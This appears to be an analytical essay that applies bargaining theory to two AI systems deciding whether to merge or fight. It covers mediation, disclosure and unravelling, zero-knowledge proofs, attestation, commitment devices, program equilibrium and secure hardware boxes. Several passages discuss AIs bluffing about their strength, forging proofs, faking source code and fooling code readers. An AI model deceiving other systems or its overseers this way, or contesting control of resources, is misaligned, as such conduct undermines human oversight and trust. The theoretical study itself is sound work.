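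A and M then fight 4 percent of the time, the lowest rate any procedure can achieve in this example. They would fight 20 percent of the time if A made an offer, and 12 percent if M made a demand. An arbitrator could also achieve 4 percent by awarding a weak M exactly 0.44, but A would reject that division if it could, because A would know from the number that M was weak. The mediator also gives a weak M 0.44 on average, but without always revealing its type.

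This method requires confidentiality and a mediator who is willing to give up. When the mediator ends the talks, A can infer that M is strong, and both sides would then prefer a deal. But if they expected the talks to resume, a weak M could claim strength without risk. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may be no better than direct talks when the mediator cannot commit to quitting.

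Two AIs might use a program as their mediator. The program would not need power over them or a way to check M's claim. Both AIs would have to trust it to keep M's report secret and draw its random numbers fairly. They would also have to refrain from reopening talks after it had stopped, which no program can enforce while each AI still controls its own forces.

### Why the problem differs from buying and selling

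Economists have a similar impossibility result for trade. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, a seller owns an object, and the seller and a potential buyer each know only their own valuation of it. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The result assumes that both take part willingly after learning their own valuations, and that nobody subsidises them.

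If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade, to make trade fully efficient. Without a subsidy, the best available procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so it misses many smaller gains.

The theorem depends on uncertainty about whether trade is worthwhile, a condition that *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) also states. If everyone knew that the buyer valued the object more than any possible seller did, a fixed price between the two ranges would always work. A and M already know that a deal would be better than fighting, but they can still fail to reach one. Bester and Wärneryd identify this as the difference between their result and the theorem about trade.

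Attitudes to risk could weaken both results. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the impossibility of efficient trade depends on an assumption about preferences that rules out strong risk aversion. Traders who are risk-averse enough can trade efficiently despite their private information. The same is true of a merger. If A values a share by its square root, half the stake is worth about 0.71 to it, while fighting is worth at most 0.6. A fixed, even split would then satisfy A and both types of M for any q.

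### How well the assumptions fit a merger

These results assume that M can only make claims about its strength. If M could show A evidence it could not fake, the procedure could treat strong and weak types differently without risking a fight, and the argument that all types must receive the same share would fail.

They also assume that each side knows its type before it agrees to take part. M would normally meet this condition, at least if it had tested itself. If M knew no more about its own type than A does, the two could always agree on a share.

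Bester and Wärneryd reached the same kind of impossibility result with a binding contract, so the finality of a merger does not guarantee a deal. A strong M would still refuse to sign if its average share under the contract was smaller than what it expected to get from fighting.

Binding agreements can help if the two sides' private information is correlated, so that each side can infer something about the other's from its own. Fey and Ramsay study two states that each know only their own payoff from conflict. Every pair of payoffs that adds up to less than 1 is equally likely. If either state can fight after seeing the terms, no procedure can guarantee peace.

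But a simple rule works if both states must accept the result in advance. Each state reports its conflict payoff and receives that amount, unless the reports add up to 1 or more. In that case someone must have lied, and each state receives its reported payoff minus 1. A state whose true payoff is 0.4 could report 0.7, but half the time the reports would add up to 1 or more and it would get −0.3. On average, it would get only 0.2.

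A and M might have correlated information about their strength. For example, A could partly infer how likely M is to have found a flaw from how well A maintains its defences. But a negative payoff leaves a side worse off than receiving nothing, and someone would have to impose that loss. Fey and Ramsay have in mind a powerful third party. A and M may not have one, and M might not be willing to give a successor that power before knowing its own share.

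AIs may also have options other than fighting or merging. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) adds intermediate forms of coercion, such as sanctions and cyberattacks. In its models, a side that privately expects more from war may be less likely to fight, or may receive worse terms, contrary to the usual results. AIs could easily use cyberattacks without starting an all-out conflict, so the thresholds above are most reliable when each side's only real alternative to merging is to fight.

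### When merging creates extra value

The impossibility results also assume that nobody adds to the stake. Fey and Ramsay show that an outside power could guarantee peace by paying the difference between the strongest types' demands and what is available. In the numerical example, this payment is 0.1 − 0.3q when q is below 1/3, so it never exceeds 0.1. In other cases it can approach the value of the entire prize.

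An outsider with enough resources may not exist, but the merger itself might create the extra value. Suppose A cares most about what happens on Earth, while M doesn't mind where its resources are. A successor could give A more of Earth and M more of the resources elsewhere, so that both do better than if every resource were split in the same proportion.

If the successor is worth 1.1 instead of 1, it can provide 0.5 for M's goals and 0.6 for A's. A strong M expects no more than 0.5 from fighting, and A expects no more than 0.6 even if it is certain that M is weak. Both sides would accept this division whatever the value of q, which removes the impossibility when only M's strength is hidden. When both sides have hidden strength, as in the example with total losses of 0.2, the successor would have to be worth 1.2 for the same result.

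The extra value has to come from serving both sets of goals. Savings from ending the rivalry, such as no longer maintaining two sets of defences, would also go to whichever side won a fight. If the winner's prize also rose to 1.1, a strong M would demand 0.56, and an A that was sure M was weak would demand 0.67. Together they would want 1.23, which is still more than the 1.1 available.

Even the right kind of gain doesn't ensure that A will make a generous offer. With a successor worth 1.1, A can keep 0.6 by offering M 0.5. If A offers 0.2 instead, it keeps 0.9 if M is weak and gets 0.3 from a fight if M is strong. The low offer is better for A on average whenever q is below 0.5.

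## Voluntary disclosure and where it stops

The impossibility results need not hold if M can offer verifiable disclosure, meaning evidence it can withhold but not fake. Only a strong M can then prove that it is strong. Economists showed in the early 1980s that this option can reveal the truth about every type, including those that would rather hide it.

### How silence gives weak types away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the label vague or blank but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that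 a box with a blank label is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best by stating the true number.

To apply this to M, suppose its chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and that it can prove the figure without losing anything. Suppose also that M's share equals A's estimate of that chance. Since both sides lose the same amount by fighting, this share splits the savings from avoiding a fight evenly.

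| Types still silent | Strength A infers from silence | Types that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | None |

At first A treats a silent M as average, so the two strongest types do better by showing their evidence. A silent M must then be one of the two weaker types, so A lowers its estimate of M's strength to 0.35. An M with a strength of 0.4 now does better by disclosing too. Only the weakest type stays silent, so A can infer its strength from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. Both sides can work through the reasoning before M decides what to show, so the rounds don't have to take place.

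Bluffing disappears, since a weak M gets 0.3 whether it speaks or not. Each type of M gets a share equal to its true strength, and nobody fights. No rule has to force M to disclose. Grossman asked whether the law should make sellers reveal the quality of their goods, and found that under these conditions a ban on lying is enough. The result holds even for a seller who will never deal with the buyer again and so is most tempted to mislead. M is in that position because a merger is final.

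In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. According to Milgrom, this result requires costless communication and a buyer who can tell when the salesman is withholding something. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies the argument to strength in combat, but notes that its conditions don't always hold even when disclosure is feasible.

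### When M may have no evidence

A strong M might be unable to prove its strength. Clifton suggests that two very complex AI civilisations might have to run resource-intensive simulations to learn how willing the other is to fight, and might still doubt that they had seen the other's real information. The problem could also arise much earlier, if AIs become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's inner workings. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. Explaining the contribution to a patient might take four years' worth of medical training, while "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check. The people who oversee A could be in the same position as the patient if M's evidence were too technical for them.

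If even one type can't prove its strength, weaker types can gain by staying silent. Suppose that an M with a strength of 0.6 owes its advantage to strategic judgement, which it can't demonstrate, while the other three types can still prove their strength. An M with a strength of 0.5 discloses as before. A silent M could now have a strength of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6, so A estimates it at about 0.43. An M with a strength of 0.4 therefore stays silent. The strongest M is offered 0.43 but expects 0.5 from fighting, so it fights.

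A may also not know whether M has any evidence. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) credits the economists Dye and Shin with showing that this kind of doubt can stop unravelling. In the apple example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. But if M can test itself in private, A may not know whether it has done so, because an M that did badly can pretend that it never ran the tests.

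Suppose that each type has a 50% chance of holding proof of its strength. Types of 0.5 and 0.6 show their proof if they have it. The two weaker types stay silent whether or not they have proof, because A can't distinguish them from a strong M without proof. A then estimates the strength of a silent M at about 0.42, and the weakest M gains 0.12 from A's doubt. A strong M without proof again refuses the offer and fights, which happens one time in eight.

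M's silence is more suspicious when A thinks M is more likely to have proof of its strength. In this example, an M with a strength of 0.4 would disclose only if A thought there was at least a two-thirds chance that M had proof. A could therefore benefit from learning which tests M has run, even without seeing the results.

### What disclosure costs M, and who gains from it

Producing evidence might use up computing power or time that M needs for other purposes. Suppose M loses 0.06 of the stake this way, and A again begins by treating a silent M as average. An M with a strength of 0.6 discloses first, followed by an M with a strength of 0.5. The process stops there, because an M with a strength of 0.4 would gain only 0.05 over the 0.35 that A offers a silent M, which is less than it would lose by producing the evidence. If A were more suspicious from the start and offered a silent M only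 0.3, this M would disclose too.

This failure does little harm, because A and both silent types prefer a share of 0.35 to fighting. The outcome is much worse if producing evidence uses up more than 0.1, because the strongest M would then keep less than 0.5 and would rather fight than disclose.

For M to disclose voluntarily, disclosure also has to bring it better terms. Unravelling works in the four-type example because M's share rises with its proven strength. But when A makes a final offer in the original two-type example, a strong M gets 0.5 whether it proves its strength or stays silent and fights. All the benefit of disclosure goes to A, which gets 0.5 instead of 0.3. M therefore has no reason to produce the evidence if doing so has any downside.

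M has a much stronger reason to disclose its strength when M makes the demand. Proving its strength would then raise a strong M's average payoff from 0.58 to 0.70, so it would give up as much as 0.12 to provide the evidence. If A wants to see that evidence, it should therefore leave M some of what they save by not fighting. But a promise to do so may not be enough, because A can go back to offering 0.5 once it has seen the evidence.

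### When the evidence exposes a weak point

M may withhold even free and conclusive evidence if showing it would put M in danger. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how this can happen by adding a weak point to Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which country 1 makes an offer to country 2 without knowing country 2's strength. Country 2's weak point is in one of two places, which country 1 considers equally likely.

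Country 1 can make a sneak attack on one of the two places, whether or not there is a war. It gains if it picks the weak point, but if it picks the other place it loses more than it would have gained. With even odds it expects to lose by attacking, so it attacks neither. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn where the weak point is, and Country 1 would then attack it.

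To add this to the two-type example, suppose a successful attack on M's weak point takes 0.15 from M and gives A 0.10, while A loses 0.12 if it attacks the wrong place. Without inspections, A expects to lose 0.01 by attacking, so it does not attack.

| | Strong M's payoff | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| M stays silent, refuses an offer of 0.2 and fights | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| M admits inspectors, accepts 0.5, and A attacks the weak point | 0.35 | 0.60 |
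| M admits inspectors, accepts 0.5, and A does not attack | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Since A can attack whether or not M accepts the offer, A's knowledge of the weak point doesn't change the lowest offer a strong M will take, which is still 0.5. M then loses 0.15 to the attack and ends up with 0.35, so it does better by staying silent and fighting. A weak M has even less reason to let inspectors in, since it would be left with 0.05 instead of 0.2.

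Unravelling never begins, because a strong M prefers fighting to being inspected even if A takes silence as proof of weakness and offers 0.2. Because every type stays silent, A learns nothing from silence. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that when country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, a strong country 2 goes to war even though it could have proved its strength.

More generous terms would help only if they made up for the damage from the attack. If the two sides split the savings from avoiding a fight evenly, a strong M that disclosed would be offered 0.6 and keep 0.45 after the attack, which is less than 0.5. It would disclose only if the attack took less than 0.1.

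A also loses because M can't trust it. A would get 0.5 if it saw the evidence and didn't attack the weak point, but only 0.3 if it fought a strong M. After the inspection, though, A gains another 0.10 by attacking, and M can foresee this. A needs a way to commit to not attacking before it inspects the evidence.

An M that is strong because it knows a flaw in A's defences has a worse problem. If M demonstrates the flaw, A can repair it. Suppose the flaw is the whole difference between a strong M and a weak one. After the repair, M's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and A needs to offer only 0.2, so M has lost 0.3 by proving that it was strong. Japan was in a similar position before its war with Russia in 1904.

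### Proving strength without revealing its source

Clifton points out that unravelling works again in the weak-point example if a country can show how strong it is without revealing the secret behind its strength, but warns that it may be hard to limit what the other side learns.

An outside organisation could test M's abilities and report only the scores. Unless M cheats, it can deliberately score below its true ability but not above it, so a score gives a lower bound on that ability. If M chooses which scores to release, it can show only the favourable ones, like Milgrom's salesman. A can treat missing scores as bad only if it knows they exist. The testers would therefore have to fix the list of tasks in advance and report on all of them.

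Even a complete set of scores would show only that M can do at least that well on those tasks. To learn about the odds of winning, the testers would need tasks that resemble the fight, such as breaking into a replica of A's defences. A might not want M to practise on an accurate replica, and M might not want the testers to record its methods.

Alternatively, a third party could examine everything and pass on only its conclusion. This is called attestation. In the weak-point example, an inspector would learn both M's strength and the location of its weak point but tell A only that M is strong. M would then get 0.5 without suffering the attack, and A would get 0.5 instead of 0.3. This requires M to trust the inspector not to reveal the location, and A to trust that the inspector won't be deceived or bribed.

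Attestation can address the odds of winning more directly than test scores can, because an inspector can take into account secrets that M would never show A. But M's chance of winning also depends on A's strength. An inspector that had seen only M's secrets could confirm that M knows a way into a certain kind of system, but not that A still relies on such systems. To estimate p, the inspector would need access to both sides' secrets, which would make it a valuable target for both.

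### Cryptographic proofs and how long they keep a secret

A party can prove some facts without trusting an inspector to keep secrets by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers invented the idea in the mid-1980s and can construct such a proof for any claim that has a checkable proof, as Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

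In March 2026, researchers at Google and three other institutions used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a more efficient quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic, without publishing the method. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one version of the attack needs 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the basic operations that take the most resources. The researchers believed progress in quantum computing had made it unsafe to publish such methods in detail, but they wanted people to know how urgently they should replace the old cryptography.

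They proved only that they have a circuit, meaning a sequence of operations, that stays within a stated size and correctly performs the most computationally demanding step of the attack on most inputs. This is much narrower than the headline estimate. To produce the proof, they ran a public program that checked the secret circuit on about 9,000 inputs. The program generated those inputs from the circuit, which made it hard to design a faulty circuit that would pass. The researchers acknowledged that their statement revealed two facts about their method, neither of which they considered surprising.

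The program that checked the proof was less secure than the mathematics behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in that program to forge a better result. Google's original code accepted a proof that a circuit used no Toffoli gates, when it really used about 6 million. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs still require trust, but in software and the people who build it rather than in scientific experts. A would have particular reason to worry, because an M that was good at breaking into computers might also be good at forging proofs.

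The secret lasted about two months, until *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented a circuit that needed about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's but at least 6.5 percent fewer Toffoli gates. By September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had reported that an open challenge had produced a circuit that needed fewer resources than either.

Craig Gidney, one of Google's researchers, had not expected the secret to survive the year. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains that this was partly because the team's earlier papers contained the key ideas. It also gives three reasons why this kind of announcement is likely to fail in general. The announcement attracts more people to the problem, perhaps a hundred times as many. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. And everyone learns from the proof who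 holds the secret, and therefore whom to threaten for it. Gidney now thinks researchers should simply publish.

All three reasons would apply to M. If M proved that it could break into a particular program that A uses, A would know where to search for the flaw and that the search would succeed. A might also replace the program without finding the flaw. And A would know that M was dangerous, which could give A a reason to attack before the merger was complete.

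A cryptographic proof also reveals little about the odds of winning unless the proven fact would decide a fight. Google's researchers proved that they had an efficient circuit, but nobody could run the attack. According to Bischoff, the largest quantum computer in July 2026 had just under 100 logical qubits, less than a tenth of what the circuit needed. M could prove in the same way that it has code that defeats a specified piece of software, but it could not prove that A would fail to notice the break-in or that the break-in would win the fight, because a program cannot check either claim.

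### An attested discovery in December 2026

A few months later, governments vouched for a discovery whose discoverers had published neither the method nor a proof. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses were mathematical, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

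Outsiders had government statements to rely on as well as the companies' word. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a warning on 2 December. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, but would not say which algorithms or whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partners through classified channels, so its confirmation may not have been fully independent of theirs.

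This is good evidence that the discovery is real. The agencies had the expertise to judge it and no obvious reason to help the companies exaggerate. But a rival would learn little from it about how much stronger the discovery made the companies. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report suggesting that the companies would need more computing power to use their findings. The value of the discovery also depends on the target. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

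When a method stays secret, outsiders can't check how dangerous it is. On 30 November, after two weeks of rumours that an AI had broken widely used encryption, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards. One described a new quantum attack. Because the details were public, cryptographers could work out that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, which makes it harmless (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Nobody outside the companies and the agencies can make that calculation for the weaknesses announced on 5 December.

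Even this limited disclosure reduced the value of the discovery to an attacker. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and both companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. The companies wanted defenders to respond this way. If M announced a similar discovery to get better terms, A could also replace the affected systems without learning the method. M's advantage would last only until A finished replacing them, so A could gain by prolonging the talks.

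### How much a partial proof has to establish

Partial evidence that M is strong can still prevent a fight, because A doesn't need to be certain. In the two-type example, A makes an offer that both types accept once it believes M is at least 60 percent likely to be strong.

Suppose that every strong M can prove it has made a discovery like the one in December, and that one in five weak Ms can also prove this but lacks the computing power to use the discovery. M loses nothing by showing the proof, and seeing it doesn't help A defend itself. If q is 0.5, a proof raises A's confidence that M is strong to 83 percent, and A offers 0.5. An M that shows no proof must be weak, so A offers it 0.2. Every type accepts, and the probability of a fight falls from 50 percent to zero. A's average payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.62, even though A sometimes offers a weak M that has the proof more than it needs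 to.

The same evidence would not get M the safe offer if A had started out more doubtful. If q is 0.2, the proof raises A's confidence only to 56 percent, so A still makes the low offer and a strong M still fights. Even with q at 0.5, A makes the safe offer only if at most two thirds of weak Ms have the same proof, so A would have to know how common such discoveries are among weaker systems. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs separately, which suggests that other developers with similar models could do the same. The more systems that can make such a discovery, the less it would reveal about M's strength.

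## Disclosure under a binding agreement

A strong M hides evidence that would expose a weak point because A could use that evidence against it. In the 2017 online discussion of AI mergers, the participant who expected AIs to merge at once suggested a way around this. M says it has a hidden advantage and wants a larger share. A asks for proof, and M answers that giving proof would waste the advantage. The two then agree on a procedure for checking the claim, and A binds itself in advance to concede more if the check confirms it. A might do this by building the successor, with the promise already in its code, while M watches.

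A has to commit to a concession before M reveals its evidence. If M first demonstrates a flaw in A's defences, A can repair it and offer only 0.2. If A has already bound itself to concede 0.55 for proof of such a flaw, A can still repair it, but M keeps the 0.55.

Other participants doubted that the two sides could reach such an agreement. M reveals information just by saying that it has an advantage, and the advantage might itself be a way of cheating on binding promises. To prove that its promise is binding, A might have to show M the successor's code and reveal its own secrets in the process. One participant suspected that a lack of information severe enough to cause a fight might also stop the two sides from agreeing to exchange information, and asked whether anyone had analysed the question formally, which DiGiovanni and Clifton have since done.

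### Devices that disclose only to each other

In the model, each side learns its type and then submits a device, which works like a self-executing contract. M's device examines A's device, then determines whether to disclose M's type to A and what M does in the dispute. A's device does the same for A. A device can withhold a type but cannot misstate it. M can therefore make disclosure conditional, showing its evidence to A only if A has already bound itself.

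Let t be the pair of types, and let u_j(t, a) be side j's payoff when the types are t and the two sides take the actions a. A plan μ assigns actions to every pair of types and may use a random draw that both sides can see. Let x_j(t_j) be side j's expected payoff when its type is t_j, and let E[… | t_j] be an average over everything that side j does not know.

The payoffs x are feasible if some plan produces them:

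x_j(t_j) = E[u_j(t, μ(t)) | t_j]

They are interim individually rational if the other side has a punishment τ that leaves every type of side j with no more than x_j(t_j), whatever action a_j it takes:

x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, (a_j, τ)) | t_j]

"Interim" means that each side judges the deal when it knows its own type but not the other's. The punishment τ must work without knowledge of side j's type. In a merger, the natural punishment is to refuse the deal and fight. The condition therefore holds if each type of M gets at least its conflict payoff and A gets, on average, at least what it expects from fighting.

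The game between devices has an equilibrium with payoffs x exactly when x is feasible and interim individually rational. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

The proof constructs the two devices, d_A and d_M. If A has submitted d_A, then d_M discloses M's type and carries out M's part of the plan. Otherwise, d_M discloses nothing and punishes A. The device d_A treats M the same way. When both sides submit these devices, each learns the other's type, so they have all the information the plan requires. If M submits a different device, d_A punishes M, and by the second condition M gets no more than x_M(t_M). M therefore cannot gain by switching, and neither can A.

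The punishing device keeps its owner's type secret because the punishment may work only if the other side doesn't know that type. If A rejects the agreement, it must not learn where M's weak point is.

The economist Françoise Forges had earlier proved a similar theorem for devices that make conditional promises but cannot disclose anything. In that setting the payoffs must meet a third condition, incentive compatibility. No type may do better when the plan treats it as some other type s_j:

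x_j(t_j) ≥ E[u_j(t, μ(s_j, t_other)) | t_j]

The impossibility result for bargaining procedures, under which a guaranteed merger must give both types the same average share, depends on this truth-telling condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the condition because their devices respond to a verified type instead of a reported one. A weak M would still prefer a strong M's share, but it lacks the evidence needed to get that share.

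### Solving the weak-point example

In the weak-point example, a successful attack takes 0.15 from M and gives A 0.10. Suppose A's device commits A to giving 0.55 to a strong M and 0.2 to a weak one, and to not attacking. M's device discloses M's strength and weak point only if A's device contains all of these commitments.

| | A makes a final offer of 0.2 | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak M gets | 0.20 | 0.20 |
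| Strong M gets | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| A gets if M is weak | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A gets if M is strong | 0.30 | 0.45 |

A strong M fights if there is no agreement. The agreement saves the 0.2 that the fight would have destroyed, of which M gains 0.05 and A gains 0.15. It also works for every value of q. If q is 0.2, no procedure based on claims alone can guarantee a deal, but under the agreement A and M always merge, and A's average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.73.

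The promise not to attack is essential, because an attack would leave M with 0.40, less than it expects from fighting.

The strong side's share could also be 0.6 instead of 0.55. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), a longer version of the same work, sets that share equal to the strong side's chance of winning, which would be 0.6 here.

They also show that choosing what to reveal is not always a substitute for a binding agreement. In one of their games, a village's warriors camp on a mountain, and tougher warriors camp higher. The village may reveal as much or as little about the camp's position as it likes. In the equilibrium they describe, the village reveals the position only when the warriors are tough enough, and in some of the remaining cases, a different outcome would have been better for both sides.

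The agreement partly answers the objection that M weakens its advantage by mentioning it. Weak and strong Ms submit the same device, so A learns nothing from M's willingness to take part. (A weak M is indifferent in this version, but A could promise it 0.21 to make sure it joins.) A learns M's type only after binding itself. M should therefore accept the procedure without first announcing that it has an advantage. But if the procedure broke down after A saw the result, A would know there was a flaw to look for.

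### Programs that run each other

The devices in the proof cooperate only with one exact counterpart. If A's device made the same promises in slightly different code, M's device would treat it as a refusal and fight. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz used a program with the same limitation to show how programs that read each other's code can cooperate. His program cooperates if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own.

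A more flexible rule would be to cooperate with any program that would cooperate in return. But if A's program and M's program each simulate the other to predict what it will do, neither ever reaches an answer. Caspar Oesterheld solved this by having each program cooperate with a small probability ε without simulating anything, and otherwise simulate the other program's response to it and copy that. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. The program simulating it then cooperates too, as does each program further up the chain, including the original one.

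DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this method to hidden types. M's program runs A's program to see whether it would disclose A's type and, if so, runs it again to see whether it would keep A's side of the agreement. If A's program passes both tests, M's program keeps M's side. Otherwise, it punishes A. A second routine uses similar tests to decide whether to disclose M's type. Both routines sometimes skip a test and cooperate outright.

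Each program now runs the other more than once, so the number of runs grows exponentially with simulation depth. A shared random signal determines whether all the runs at the same depth skip their tests, and the process is certain to stop once the runs at two successive depths skip them. The signal does not reveal a program's depth, because a program that could detect it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real run.

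The price of this method is that a cheat sometimes meets a program that cooperates outright. The gain from submitting a different program is at most

δ = u × (1 / (1 − ε)² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff that anyone can get, or about 1 in the example. The depths in the table follow from the stopping rule.

| ε | Upper limit on the gain from cheating | Average depth before two successive levels skip their tests |
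|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | About 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | About 1 million |

When ε is 0.1, the limit on what a side can gain by cheating is higher than the 0.2 that a merger saves, so the guarantee is worth little. A smaller ε lowers this limit but requires far more computation.

Programs can also avoid the circularity by proving things about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Earlier work by Critch and colleagues established that two copies of this program both find the proof if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof of the other's cooperation. No opponent can exploit such a program, so it avoids the small loss that comes with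 ε. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their programs have no hidden types, so the results cover promises but not disclosure.

Both methods require programs that another system can analyse. Lin and colleagues point out that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do, so they use language models as approximate readers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models submitted programs that receive each other's code before play begins. The models wrote routines that parsed the opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it. This is encouraging, but a program can fool an approximate reader, and M would have a strong incentive to write one that looked more binding than it was.

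### Copies in a sealed box

An AI that shares its code may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that as soon as one side shares its program, the other may be able to learn that side's type without disclosing anything in return. The AIs might avoid this by keeping their strategy and their private information in separate modules and sharing only the strategy module. Alternatively, each could place a copy of itself in a secure box.

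Inside the box, the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. They work out what the two devices would do and report only the results to the originals. If a copy tries to send out information that the other side's device has withheld, the box deletes everything inside it. The AIs do not need a mediator, because the copies make all the decisions and the box only enforces secrecy.

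In the weak-point example, M's copy would show A's copy everything, and the box would output a share of 0.55 or 0.2. A could infer M's strength from the share but not the location of the weak point, so A would no longer need to promise not to attack.

The box could also help the two sides estimate p, which depends on the secrets of both. Their copies could try M's methods on an exact replica of A's defences without either original learning the details.

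Engineers already make hardware that resembles such a box. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides its code and data even from the machine's owner, and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it to sell inventions. An inventor has to reveal an idea to show that it is worth buying, but a buyer who has seen the idea no longer needs to pay. In the proposed scheme, AI agents for the two parties examine the invention and bargain over it inside the hardware. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything.

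Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, apply the same idea to war. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons, and the generals negotiate based on what they saw. Both have committed to forget it afterwards, so neither can use it in an attack. People cannot commit to forgetting, but an AI can if the hardware reliably erases the copy that did the inspecting. Schlegel and Sun cite evidence that running language models in this protected mode on recent chips reduces performance by no more than 7 percent. They also acknowledge that researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware, for instance from its timing and patterns of memory access.

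Even without a technical breakthrough, a valuable enough secret gives the hardware's providers a reason to steal it. Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers so that k of them would have to collude to recover it. Let d be the probability of detecting any one provider's breach, and let L be what each provider loses if the group is caught. Stealing does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

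k × L × (1 − (1 − d)^k) / (1 − d)^k.

If d is 0.5, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth L, and three providers can protect a secret worth 21 times L. But in a dispute over the whole future, M's secret could be worth far more than any chip maker has to lose. A might also try to break into the hardware.

A copy would have to decide whether its box was genuine before revealing anything. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) deals with a similar case, in which a language model represents an inventor and chooses which technical details to disclose in a protected environment.

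### Fake code and real promises

The box is of little use if M puts a fake in it. A participant in the 2017 discussion objected that an AI could fake its source code, and that proving one's goals would become harder as both sides became more advanced. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle, since each side must show that the code it shared governs its behaviour. In an online discussion of Clifton's essay, a reader asked how an AI could tell a true copy from a fake. One of the essay's co-authors replied that, as far as they knew, no paper in the field had really addressed this. They thought advanced AIs might find a solution people cannot anticipate, but might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

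Secure hardware can prove that a particular program is running on a particular chip, but not that the same program controls M's data centres or that M has no copies elsewhere.

Whether a fake copy would succeed depends on what M needs to prove. If M is strong because it can break into A's systems, its copy can show this inside the box, and a weak M's copy would fail the test however well disguised. If M's strength comes from hidden hardware or secret allies, a fake copy could carry false records, so A would need evidence from outside the box. Promises are the hardest to verify, because a copy of A agreeing not to attack doesn't by itself stop the original from attacking.

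A merger could reduce this last difficulty, because the successor can keep the promise on A's behalf. A and M might build the successor together and leave the merger weight blank for the box to fill in. Once both had handed over their resources, A could not break its promise of 0.55. The danger of an attack during the handover would remain.

### Choosing among many possible agreements

The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium without fighting exists, but not that A and M will reach it. Fighting also satisfies both of the theorem's conditions. If A's device fights no matter what M submits, M can do no better than fight, and the same is true for A if M's device always fights.

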